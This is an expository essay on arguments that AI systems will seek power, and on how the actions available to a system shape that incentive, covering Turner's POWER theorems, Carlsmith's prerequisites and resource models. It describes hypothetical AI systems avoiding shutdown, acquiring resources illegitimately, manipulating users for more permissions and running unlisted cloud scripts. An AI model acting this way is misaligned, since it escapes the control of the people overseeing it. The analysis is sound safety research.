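# How the Actions Available to an AI System Affect Whether It Seeks Power

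## Action spaces and the argument that AI systems will seek power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as money, computing power and continued operation, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, which are the things an agent values for their own sake. If the claim is right, we can predict some of what a capable AI system will pursue without knowing anything about its final goals. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI have relied on this claim since the late 2000s, mostly to argue that advanced systems will seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

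Seeking power requires taking actions, and AI systems differ greatly in what they can do. Some only write replies for a person to read, while others browse the web, run programs and spend money. The set of actions a system can take at a given point is its action space. The argument that AI systems will seek power holds only if this set includes a resource-acquiring option, which is an action that leaves the system with more money, computing power, access or influence. Early statements of the argument mostly assumed that such options were available.

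### The argument in steps

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both. In the end, it breaks into computers and robs banks.

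The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Spelled out, the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom share runs roughly like this:

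1. An AI system has some final goal and picks its actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. More resources, more influence or a longer working life would raise the chance of reaching that goal, and the same goes for most other goals the system might have had.
3. Some action open to the system would gain it one of these things. (Here the argument assumes an available resource-acquiring option.)
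4. The system notices that action and foresees what it would bring.
5. Nothing else the system values, and no cost or risk of the action, outweighs the gain.
6. So the system takes the action.

Omohundro goes almost directly from the usefulness of money to the bank robbery. The step between them depends on his definition of an intelligent system. In the talk that accompanied the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined it as a system that tries to accomplish a goal "by taking actions in the world". A system that acts in the world at large can presumably gain access to banks and other people's computers, but a chess program whose only output is a legal move can't, at least not in any obvious way.

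Bostrom argues more carefully. He thinks a superintelligence with mature technology would want resources almost without limit, partly because they would be so easy to acquire. One self-replicating space probe could colonise much of the observable universe. But he grants that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest in getting more, and that an agent arriving after its competitors may find nothing left to take.

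One of Bostrom's footnotes shows how much his argument depends on the agent being able to acquire resources with almost no downside. Suppose an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to count them again and again, with each check adding less than the one before. Although these gains are small, Bostrom says the agent would carry on acquiring resources indefinitely as long as doing so had no relevant downside and no alternative had higher expected utility.

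### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's thesis contains an inference from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of the whole line of argument, takes it apart. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: there are things, power supposedly among them, that would increase the chances of an agent's final goal coming about, for a wide range of goals and situations.
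- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit. The case for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is much stronger than either.

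Thorstad attributes the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit to competing motives. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A lack of opportunity can produce the same gap. Suppose a sailor with no scruples badly needs money but is three weeks from port. Money would serve his goals, so Goal Realization holds for him, but Goal Pursuit fails only because he can't reach a bank to rob.

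Thorstad does not discuss that kind of case, but it shows that the inference depends on a separate condition. This condition also matters for the catastrophic version of the argument, which depends on how much power the available options offer. Thorstad points out that many people pursue a monthly salary but very few pursue control of the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing and partly because they expect they would fail.

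### Carlsmith's prerequisites

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has done the most to explain where an AI system's options fit among the other conditions for seeking power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) and a later essay, he describes three groups of conditions that must be met before an AI system would seek power in the way people fear.

The *agency* prerequisites are that the system can search over plans and choose among them, that its behaviour actually comes from that planning, that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and that its search includes plans for gaining power illegitimately, which Carlsmith calls rogue options. The *motivation* prerequisites are that the system cares at least somewhat about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period. For example, a system that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have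 time to hack into extra computers and use them. The *incentive* prerequisite is that, given the system's options and motives, going rogue is the better choice by its own standards.

An available option therefore sits inside the incentive condition, mixed up with motives. Carlsmith gives the comparison as a diagram. As a rough expected value it comes to

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is the chance of success as the system estimates it, A is how much it values the power it would get, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, F is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and S is how good its best ordinary option is. His illustration is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She puts her chances at even. Success means $10 million and a life on the run, the way there involves lying and stealing, failure may mean the police, and the alternative is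 to keep her job.

If p is zero, the left side is −F, so the system would make an attempt only if its ordinary option were worse than failing, however much it valued the power. If p is close to one and there are many routes to choose from, the risk of failure stops mattering and the system can pick a route that avoids whatever it objects to, so its choice depends on whether A is greater than S. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments rely on an unstated assumption that we are at this second extreme, where a superintelligence can take over the world easily and by many methods. That would explain how wanting more paperclips could be enough of a motive. In less extreme cases, the details of the options matter a good deal, including what the system would end up with. Carlsmith notes that someone might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom but feel differently if the only way to take it is to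 reduce it to a nuclear wasteland.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more abstract model, in which an agent moves through a decision tree and can take only the branches available at each choice. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but also that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. On his analysis, the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

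### One model, three action spaces

What an AI system "can do" can mean several things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, usefully distinguish affordances from permissions. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the system's environment that lets it affect the world, such as a browser or a bank account. A permission is authorisation to use an affordance in a specified way, such as reading a file without changing it.

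A small firm could use the same language model for bookkeeping in three ways. In the simplest, the model is a chat assistant, and the bookkeeper types a question and reads the answer. A system whose only output is an answer that people read is called a question-answering system, or oracle. In the second, the firm lets the model open its ledgers. In the third and most capable, the firm connects a browser, a code runner and a payment account, and tells the model to keep the accounts in order. These connections are tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually by calling tools.

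| Version | Affordances | Permissions | An action the firm never listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | The person reading | Write replies | Talk the bookkeeper into doing something for it |
| File assistant | The reader and the firm's files | Write replies; read files but not change them | Repeat a password it found in a ledger |
| Agent | The reader, the files, a browser, a code runner and a payment account | Read files; browse; run scripts; pay known suppliers up to $200 | Open a free cloud account and leave a script running there |

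The nominal action space is what the designers listed or meant to grant, which is roughly what the permissions column covers. The effective action space is everything the system can bring about by combining its granted actions with other software and other people. The last column gives one example for each version. The difference is large for the agent, which may be able to get a server using its browser and code runner even though nobody at the firm gave it one. The chat assistant's effective space exceeds its nominal space only through what its reader does. Stix and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a highly advanced system could manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances and permissions. The old security rule of least privilege, under which a program holds only the permissions its task needs, restricts the nominal space directly, but it restricts the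 effective space only to the extent that the permissions account for what the system can bring about.

The effective space also depends on the model. Carlsmith describes an AI's options as depending jointly on its capabilities, its environment and its picture of the world. If the firm swaps in a stronger model and changes nothing else, the table's first three columns stay the same, but the system may be able to bring about more outcomes.

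### Options in a mathematical model

Much of the formal work on power-seeking uses Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each other state, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies an action for each state. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a policy that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … earns R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. An optimal policy has the highest expected total. Thorstad uses a small example from Alexander Turner and colleagues' 2021 work, in which an agent starts in a state where it can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down. It can move among a few states within a room but can never leave that room, and shutdown is permanent. Most ways of assigning rewards to the states make one of the rooms more attractive than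 shutdown, because the rooms contain more states that might have a high reward.

That result depends on which moves the modeller wrote in. Delete the moves to the left and right, and every possible reward function yields the same behaviour: the agent shuts down, because it can do nothing else. Turner and colleagues acknowledged the dependence when they applied their results to real machines, saying that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". (Their formal measure of power, POWER in capitals, is roughly the average value an agent could go on to obtain from a state, taken over many possible reward functions.)

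### Removing the reason or removing the means

The claim that a system is safe because it can do very little can mean two things. A narrow action space might remove the *reason* to seek power, because resources would not help the system achieve its goal. Or it might remove only the *means*, so that resources would help but the system has no way to get them, as with the sailor at sea.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, defends the bolder claim. It answers Omohundro by arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, which is the game of chess. On this view, more computing power would not make the program look for strategies outside the game, because its goal does not apply there. The post calls such strategies impossible "by definition".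 Omohundro, by contrast, predicted in his talk that systems that would benefit from rewriting their own code would treat any barriers as "problems to solve", which implies that restricting a system's actions does not remove its reason to take them.

These two are largely describing different machines, and work on causal models of incentives makes the difference precise. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw an agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. Its choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. The system can therefore raise its utility by influencing the user's opinions, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. This incentive requires an unbroken path from the decision, through the opinions,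 to the utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a parallel condition for intention, under which an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is downstream of its decision and upstream of its utility.

Either half of the path from posts through opinions to clicks can be missing. If posts had no effect on opinions but opinions still affected clicks, the system would have no incentive to influence opinions, but it would still do better if it gained control over them. Everitt and colleagues keep the older term "value of control" for this. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cautions that value in this sense need not predict what the agent does within the model.

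The same analysis applies if money replaces opinions. In the Utrecht post's chess program, money has no connection to the goal, which concerns only positions on a board. The goal of Omohundro's robot is to win games in the real world, and money would help with that. If the robot were locked in a room with a chessboard and no network, money would still be useful for its goal, but the arrow from its decisions to money would disappear. From outside, the two machines would look the same, because both would only play chess.

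An AI system that does not seek power when its action space is narrow may do so when somebody widens it. The Utrecht post concedes that a chess algorithm whose strategies extended beyond the game could be expected to find Omohundro's tactics, but dismisses the case as begging the question. For AI policy, this case is closer to the ordinary one, because people do connect the same model to more tools. Carlsmith makes a similar point about superintelligence. An owner who didn't need it could keep it locked in a box, but using it means giving it some options to affect the world. Bostrom similarly warns that an agent that cooperates for instrumental reasons could abruptly change its conduct once it found itself in a situation where cooperation no longer served its goals best.

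If the bookkeeping firm's chat assistant has no goal that money or computing power would serve, connecting a payment account gives it new abilities but no new reason to misuse them. If it already has such a goal and lacked only the means to pursue it, a year of faultless answers is weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent. However, developers often train a model further so that it can use tools well, and this training might itself give the model goals about the world outside the conversation. An experiment that adds tools and retrains the model at the same time therefore can't show whether the model already had such goals or acquired them during retraining. An experiment that keeps the model fixed and changes only what it can do has a better chance of showing whether it already had them.

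## Theorems that count the outcomes an agent can reach

A mathematical model makes it easy to keep an agent's goals fixed and change only what it can do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used such models in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to prove the best-known theorems about power-seeking. The example with two rooms and a shutdown state comes from the 2021 conference version. They remove the reward function from a Markov decision process and ask which actions would be optimal under the many reward functions that could replace it.

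In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", "tend to" means that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, not that any one agent seeks power most of the time. An agent with a particular reward function does whatever is optimal for that function.

### Measuring what an agent can reach

Turner and colleagues count an agent's options by looking at where each policy takes it. A policy's *visit distribution* lists how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. If the policy leads from state s₀ to s₁, then to s₂, and so on, the first visit counts as 1, the second as γ, the third as γ², and so on. The entry for a state visited more than once is the sum of these amounts. If chance affects the moves, the entries are expected values. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value.

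An agent's options at a state are all the visit distributions it can produce from there. This counts outcomes rather than actions, so a robot in a permanent shutdown state has exactly one option, even if it has a thousand buttons that do nothing. Turner and colleagues also disregard "dominated" options, which are never the single best choice under any reward function. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states, alternating between them is never strictly better than staying in the one with the higher reward.

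The formal measure of power is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total the agent could earn starting from s under a reward function R, and E averages over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't do anything about the state it is already in. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more of it.

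### One answer against nine acquisitions

Suppose an AI system has two actions, "answer" and "acquire". Answering takes it to a single end state, where it stays forever. Acquiring takes it to a junction, from which it can move to any of nine other end states and stay there. The reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

After answering, the system can reach only one end state, whose reward averages 1/2, so POWER there is 1/2. At the junction, it can choose the best of nine end states. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so POWER at the junction is 9/10.

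If the system maximises its average reward over an endless future, only the end state matters. Each of the ten end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and nine of them lie behind "acquire", so acquiring is best in 9 of 10 draws. Discounting weakens this tendency because the reward at the junction then also counts. In this example, the share of draws in which acquiring is optimal is exactly 1/2 + (2/5)γ. That share is 86% at γ = 0.9, 70% at γ = 0.5, and 50% at γ = 0, where the system cares only about the next state.

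Deleting "acquire" makes answering optimal under every reward function, and for γ near 1 it lowers the POWER of the starting state from 10/11 to 1/2. The rewards haven't changed, so in 9 of 10 draws the end state with the highest reward is still one of the nine that the system can no longer reach.

### What "most reward functions" means

The example draws rewards at random, but the theorems don't depend on that. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues count a claim as true for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions support it as contradict it, so a tie counts. The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions.

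The proof pairs reward functions that make "answer" optimal with ones that make "acquire" optimal. If a function makes "answer" optimal under average reward, swapping the reward of the answer's end state with that of one of the nine others gives a function that makes "acquire" optimal. The same swap never turns two different functions into one, so functions that favour answering can't be in the majority. The example allows nine swaps, each producing different functions, so if the end states' rewards all differ, functions that favour acquiring outnumber those that favour answering nine to one.

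The theorems count each rearrangement equally, whether or not it is a plausible goal for a real system. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others.

### What the environment has to look like

All of the theorems require a larger set of options to contain a *copy* of a smaller one. The larger set contains a copy if you can turn every option in the smaller set into one in the larger set by swapping pairs of states.

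| Result | What the environment must have | What follows for most reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The visit distributions at one state contain a copy of the undominated ones at another | The first state has at least as much POWER, at any γ |
| Proposition 6.9 | The visit distributions that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another; the agent can't return to its starting state after the second action (for POWER), and can reach the states behind either action only by taking that action or an equivalent one at the start (for optimality) | The first action seeks at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal, at any γ |
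| Theorem 6.13 | One set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the two sets share no states with the agent's other undominated long-run outcomes | Under average reward, the agent is at least as likely to end up in the first set |
| Corollary 6.14 | The agent can reach at least two states where it can stay for good | Under average reward, the agent tends not to end up in any given one of them |

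Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold at any discount factor, but they require symmetries that Turner and colleagues call "hard-to-satisfy". The example with one answer and nine acquisitions lacks these symmetries. The system reaches the answer's end state in one step and each of the others in two, and relabelling states can't change the number of steps in a route. If the route to the answer's end state also passed through a waiting state, both propositions would apply.

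Theorem 6.13 depends only on the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run, not on the route it takes, so it covers the example without changes. It also applies to many environments in which AI researchers train agents. For instance, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run outcomes divide into three matching sets, although irregular chance events can prevent the sets from matching.

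The claim about shutdown comes from Corollary 6.14. It implies that, under average reward, most reward functions make it optimal not to stay in a given state for good if the agent could instead reach other states in which to stay. The agent may still pass through that state many times, as a robot might cross the same spot on the floor. But an agent can never leave a terminal state, so if shutdown is one, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules fixed and varying what earns points. Moving left, into a ghost, leads to one "game over" screen, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

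The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. In a small environment with random rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal in two draws out of three. POWER averages how well the agent could do over all the goals, so large gains on a few goals can raise that average even when the other action is better for most goals.

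### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

None of these results is about money, computing power or influence. Turner and colleagues extrapolate to them in a one-sentence conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They add that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for the conjecture, although the case for catastrophe depends on it much more than on shutdown avoidance.

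The count in the example doesn't depend on the name "acquire". It would be the same if the nine end states were nine kinds of garden. To apply the theorems to resources, we would have to show that gaining them leads to a larger set of lasting outcomes, and that this set contains a copy of the set the agent could have reached without them. This seems plausible in some cases. An agent with $1,000 that it can freely keep, spend or give away can do most of what a penniless agent can, and more. But if the agent stole the money and has to hide, it has gained some options and lost others, so its new set of outcomes may not contain the required copy.

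Thorstad also argues that POWER is too thin a notion for this purpose. An agent has more POWER whenever it is better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are. A system that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales could seek POWER without taking anything from anyone.

### Agents that do not optimise

The theorems so far cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Trained AI systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. The paper treats an agent's decision-making as a procedure with a setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some rearrangement turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. It is n-fold retargetable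 if there are n such rearrangements, provided that they produce only permitted settings and never the same one twice.

In that case, each orbit contains at least n settings that favour B for every one that favours A. If we count ties on B's side, B's share is at least n/(n + 1). For the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, the first paper proved that at least half of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli raised that to at least three-quarters, because the agent can stay in any of three other states. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the general pattern that a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake grows.

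Turner and Tadepalli show that many ways of choosing are retargetable, including some very bad ones. Suppose Pac-Man has three possible outcomes (death, a cherry and an apple) and assigns them utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximises utility survives in four of the six possible orders, and so does one that minimises it. But an agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favours survival in only two orders, and is equally likely to survive or die in the other four. The theorem still holds because no order favours death, but this is a much weaker tendency.

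Some agents aren't retargetable. One example is an agent that always takes the same action. Another is DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing video games, when it played Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN never managed to pick up the first key, which it needed to leave the first room. Rewards for items in other rooms therefore couldn't affect what it learned, so no rearrangement of them would have led it to leave the room, even though the game allowed it to. Turner and Tadepalli thought in 2022 that the agents of the time were safe for a similar reason: they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

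Turner and colleagues express this in terms of POWER. They imagine an environment with five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking exactly the right action from an astronomically large number. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER at the start is 1/2 for an agent that acts randomly, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five. The permitted actions are the same in each case, so the increase comes entirely from what the agent knows how to do. For the same reason, a stronger model can have a larger effective action space with the same tools.

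### What counts as a separate outcome

Suppose the system in the example has both actions available and can now choose among 20 answers, each with its own end state. Answering then leads to 20 of the 29 end states, so it is best in 20 of 29 draws, or about 69%. POWER is 20/21 after choosing "answer", which is higher than the 9/10 after choosing "acquire". By the formal definition, answering has become the power-seeking action, even though "acquire" leads to the same end states as before.

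One objection is that the theorems depend on arbitrary choices by whoever draws the diagram. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state, every history leads to a different state, the diagram becomes an evenly branching tree, and all states have the same POWER. The modeller could also represent a single dead end as a million states.

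Turner replies that the modeller doesn't get to choose the diagram. Anyone who trains an agent has to decide what it receives as input, such as camera images or game screens, and which signals count as its actions. As long as what comes next depends only on the current input and action, these encodings and the task's own dynamics determine the diagram. Pac-Man has one "game over" screen for a given death, so it is wrong to count that death as a vast number of states. Turner accepts that if it were right, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die at once.

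I find this reply convincing about where the diagram comes from, but it doesn't determine which differences between states would matter for a goal.

For example, if an encoding treats every text a language model could produce as a separate end state, "answer" could lead to an enormous number of end states, most of which differ only in wording.

Thorstad describes a case in which the extra states are real. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around freely in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms, so most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad considers two responses. One is to accept the result, but then we could make dangerous agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland.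 The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much alike and value them similarly. He has some sympathy for the second response, but he thinks it abandons the counting argument, because we could then predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

I think the second response can keep part of the argument by counting only differences that can affect the reward. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this for Montezuma's Revenge. If every game screen can have its own reward, the reward settings that favour leaving the first room vastly outnumber the rest, because there are so many more screens outside it. If the reward depends only on the values assigned to four kinds of item, the guaranteed ratio drops to three to one, because only one of the four is available in the first room. The tendency remains but is much weaker, because most of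 its strength came from differences between screens that don't affect this simpler reward.

Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes how likely he is to commit one. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows for this, since it counts only rearrangements that produce permitted settings. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár keep the same requirement in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which applies the theorem to trained systems. If training could produce only goals that favour answering, there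 would be no permitted rearrangements to count.

### More choices and less chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask whether we could predict a superintelligent agent's choices better than by guessing if its desires were sampled at random from all possible desires. We can't do so for two one-off actions, because the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But he finds some biases in the agent's choices, and two of them matter here.

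The first is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose that each day the agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. It will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize would have to beat all the later ones to be worth taking.

The second bias is against leaving things to chance. An action with many possible outcomes is worth their average, which usually falls in the middle, while an action with only one possible outcome may be worth a great deal or very little. The less predictable action is therefore less often the best of several options. In Gallow's example with three actions, the agent picks the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the least predictable one about 29%.

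These biases can conflict when an agent considers acquiring resources, since new resources may open up choices while making the future harder to predict. In the earlier example, acquiring is best in nine-tenths of draws because the system can choose among the nine end states that "acquire" leads to. If chance picked the end state instead, acquiring would be best in only half of draws. If the system then had two separate answers with certain outcomes, acquiring would be best in about 26% of draws, compared with a third if it also led to a single certain outcome.

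Gallow also denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. If the agent has random desires and commits to a whole plan in advance, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more later choices. An action may also remain unlikely even when a bias favours it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

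### How the system chooses

In the dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner has since argued against the stronger view that the danger lies in the space of possible plans itself, whatever the AI is like. The environment determines which outcomes are available and what an agent has to give up for each, but the agent still has to select a plan. Given identical options, one system might pick whichever plan is most likely to succeed, while another might first reject dangerous plans and accept a lower chance of success. This fits the 2022 theorem, in which retargetability is a property of the decision-making procedure and not of the environment alone.

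One reply to Turner is that counting can still be a good first approximation. Someone who closes an opening between two containers of gas will almost certainly fail to trap 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of particles look like that. A device that tracked the particles could do it in principle, but the counting explanation still holds in the ordinary case. The analogy is weaker for trained AI systems, because training is meant to select particular behavior, much as the device would select particular arrangements. How well counting predicts a system's behavior depends on how well that selection works, which the theorems don't model.

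The theorems imply that if "answer" leads to one end state and "acquire" leads to k, acquiring is best in k/(k + 1) of draws under average reward. The first acquiring outcome raises that share from zero to a half, and the next eight together add only another 40 percentage points. Removing eight of the nine would therefore lower the share by 40 points, and removing the last one would lower it by another 50. Extra tools that lead to the same end states don't change the share, and extra ways to answer lower it if the system's goals distinguish between them. The number of tools a system has is therefore a poor guide to its incentives. To apply the theorems to a real system, we would need to know which lasting outcomes it can bring about on purpose, and which of those its goals would treat as different.

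## Formal models of resources available to be gained

Counting the outcomes an action leads to leaves out how much the agent would gain from the action and what it would have to give up. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model that includes both. They wanted to turn Omohundro's argument about resources into theorems, and they warn that the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find his argument obvious. The model is still useful here because it specifies what must be available before an agent will take resources.

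### Regions, resources and lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent picks an action for every region. It has a pool of resources, which it can allocate to regions or hold back. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and the action it takes determines which resources it gets back. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions, U = U₁ + … + Uₙ, and it follows a feasible strategy that maximizes U.

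In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent can enlarge its own action space. A resource is anything that unlocks actions, so technology counts as well as energy and matter. The model can represent space travel, for example. Until the agent obtains and spends the resources needed to reach a distant region, the only actions it has there do nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also suggest a rough way to represent computing power, in which the agent's actions have an effect only every hundred steps until it acquires certain resources that let it act more often.

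An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns every state of that region the same utility. Its actions there can then affect its utility only through the resources they return. A *null action* returns no resources beyond those the agent put in. A *cheap lunch* is a sequence of actions in one region where every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one returns more. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

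Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a cheap lunch to making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later return. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires every step to return what it used. Solar panels therefore qualify only if the modeller treats building them and recovering the energy as a single step.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 gives a condition under which an agent *may* take resources from a region to which it is indifferent. If one of its optimal strategies leaves enough spare resources for a cheap lunch in that region, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. If the lunch is free, such a strategy exists whatever the agent wants in other regions. The agent loses nothing by taking the extra resources, but it might do equally well without them.

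Theorem 2 gives a condition under which an optimal agent must act in region i. Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for some strategy b in the other regions, without using up anything b needs. If U(b) > u, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

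Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about region i to some extent. Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference in utility between any two states of that region. The condition becomes

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

so the agent gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose in region i, even if it leaves the region in the worst possible state.

Theorems 2 and 3 therefore apply only if some action yields more than it uses up and the resources gained are useful elsewhere. If the agent can't act in region i, there is no cheap lunch there and none of the theorems applies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, announced the paper in a blog post, *New paper*. The post summarised the result as showing that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to outweigh what extracting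 them uses up.

### An example with eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn any 0 or 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants to end up with as many 1s as possible, and it may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

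Suppose the agent's home region contains four 0s, and each 1 there is worth one unit of utility. The agent is indifferent to a second region, which also contains four bits. If the agent can act in both regions, it burns the four bits in the second region and uses the energy to set all four of its own bits to 1, for a utility of 4. If it can act only at home, it has to burn its own bits for energy, so the best it can do is burn two and set the other two to 1, for a utility of 2. The second region then stays as it was.

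The agent has the same goal in both cases. In the terms of Theorem 2, u is 2 and U(b) is 4, so every optimal strategy burns bits in the second region if the agent has access to it. Without access, the agent leaves the region alone, even though access would double its utility.

If we add a third region with four more bits that the agent can burn freely, the agent can get all the energy it needs there, so u rises to 4 and Theorem 2 no longer applies to the second region. Theorem 1 still applies, so the agent might burn the second region's bits, but it doesn't need to.

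Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that Tipler would also have to show that stripping Earth would use more resources than it yields. That seems implausible to them, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. Their reply works for an agent that can always use more energy, but not for the agent in the example, which has no use for more once all four of its bits are 1.

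### Adding costs, risks and concern

Suppose the agent must use energy to enter the second region, and can get that energy only by burning its own bits. Once it burns a bit, it can no longer set that bit to 1.

| Entry fee (units of energy) | Utility if it enters | Utility if it stays home | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | Enter |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Stay home |

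The theorems don't strictly cover cases where an agent must first give up resources to gain others, because every step of a cheap lunch has to return what it used. But the agent still compares what it would gain with what it would give up.

The same example can include a risk of failure. Suppose the fee is one unit and the attempt to enter succeeds with probability p. Success gives a utility of 3. If the attempt fails, the agent has three 0s left and can at best burn one and set another to 1, for a utility of 1. The expected utility of trying is 1 + 2p, so the agent should try only if its chance of success is above one half.

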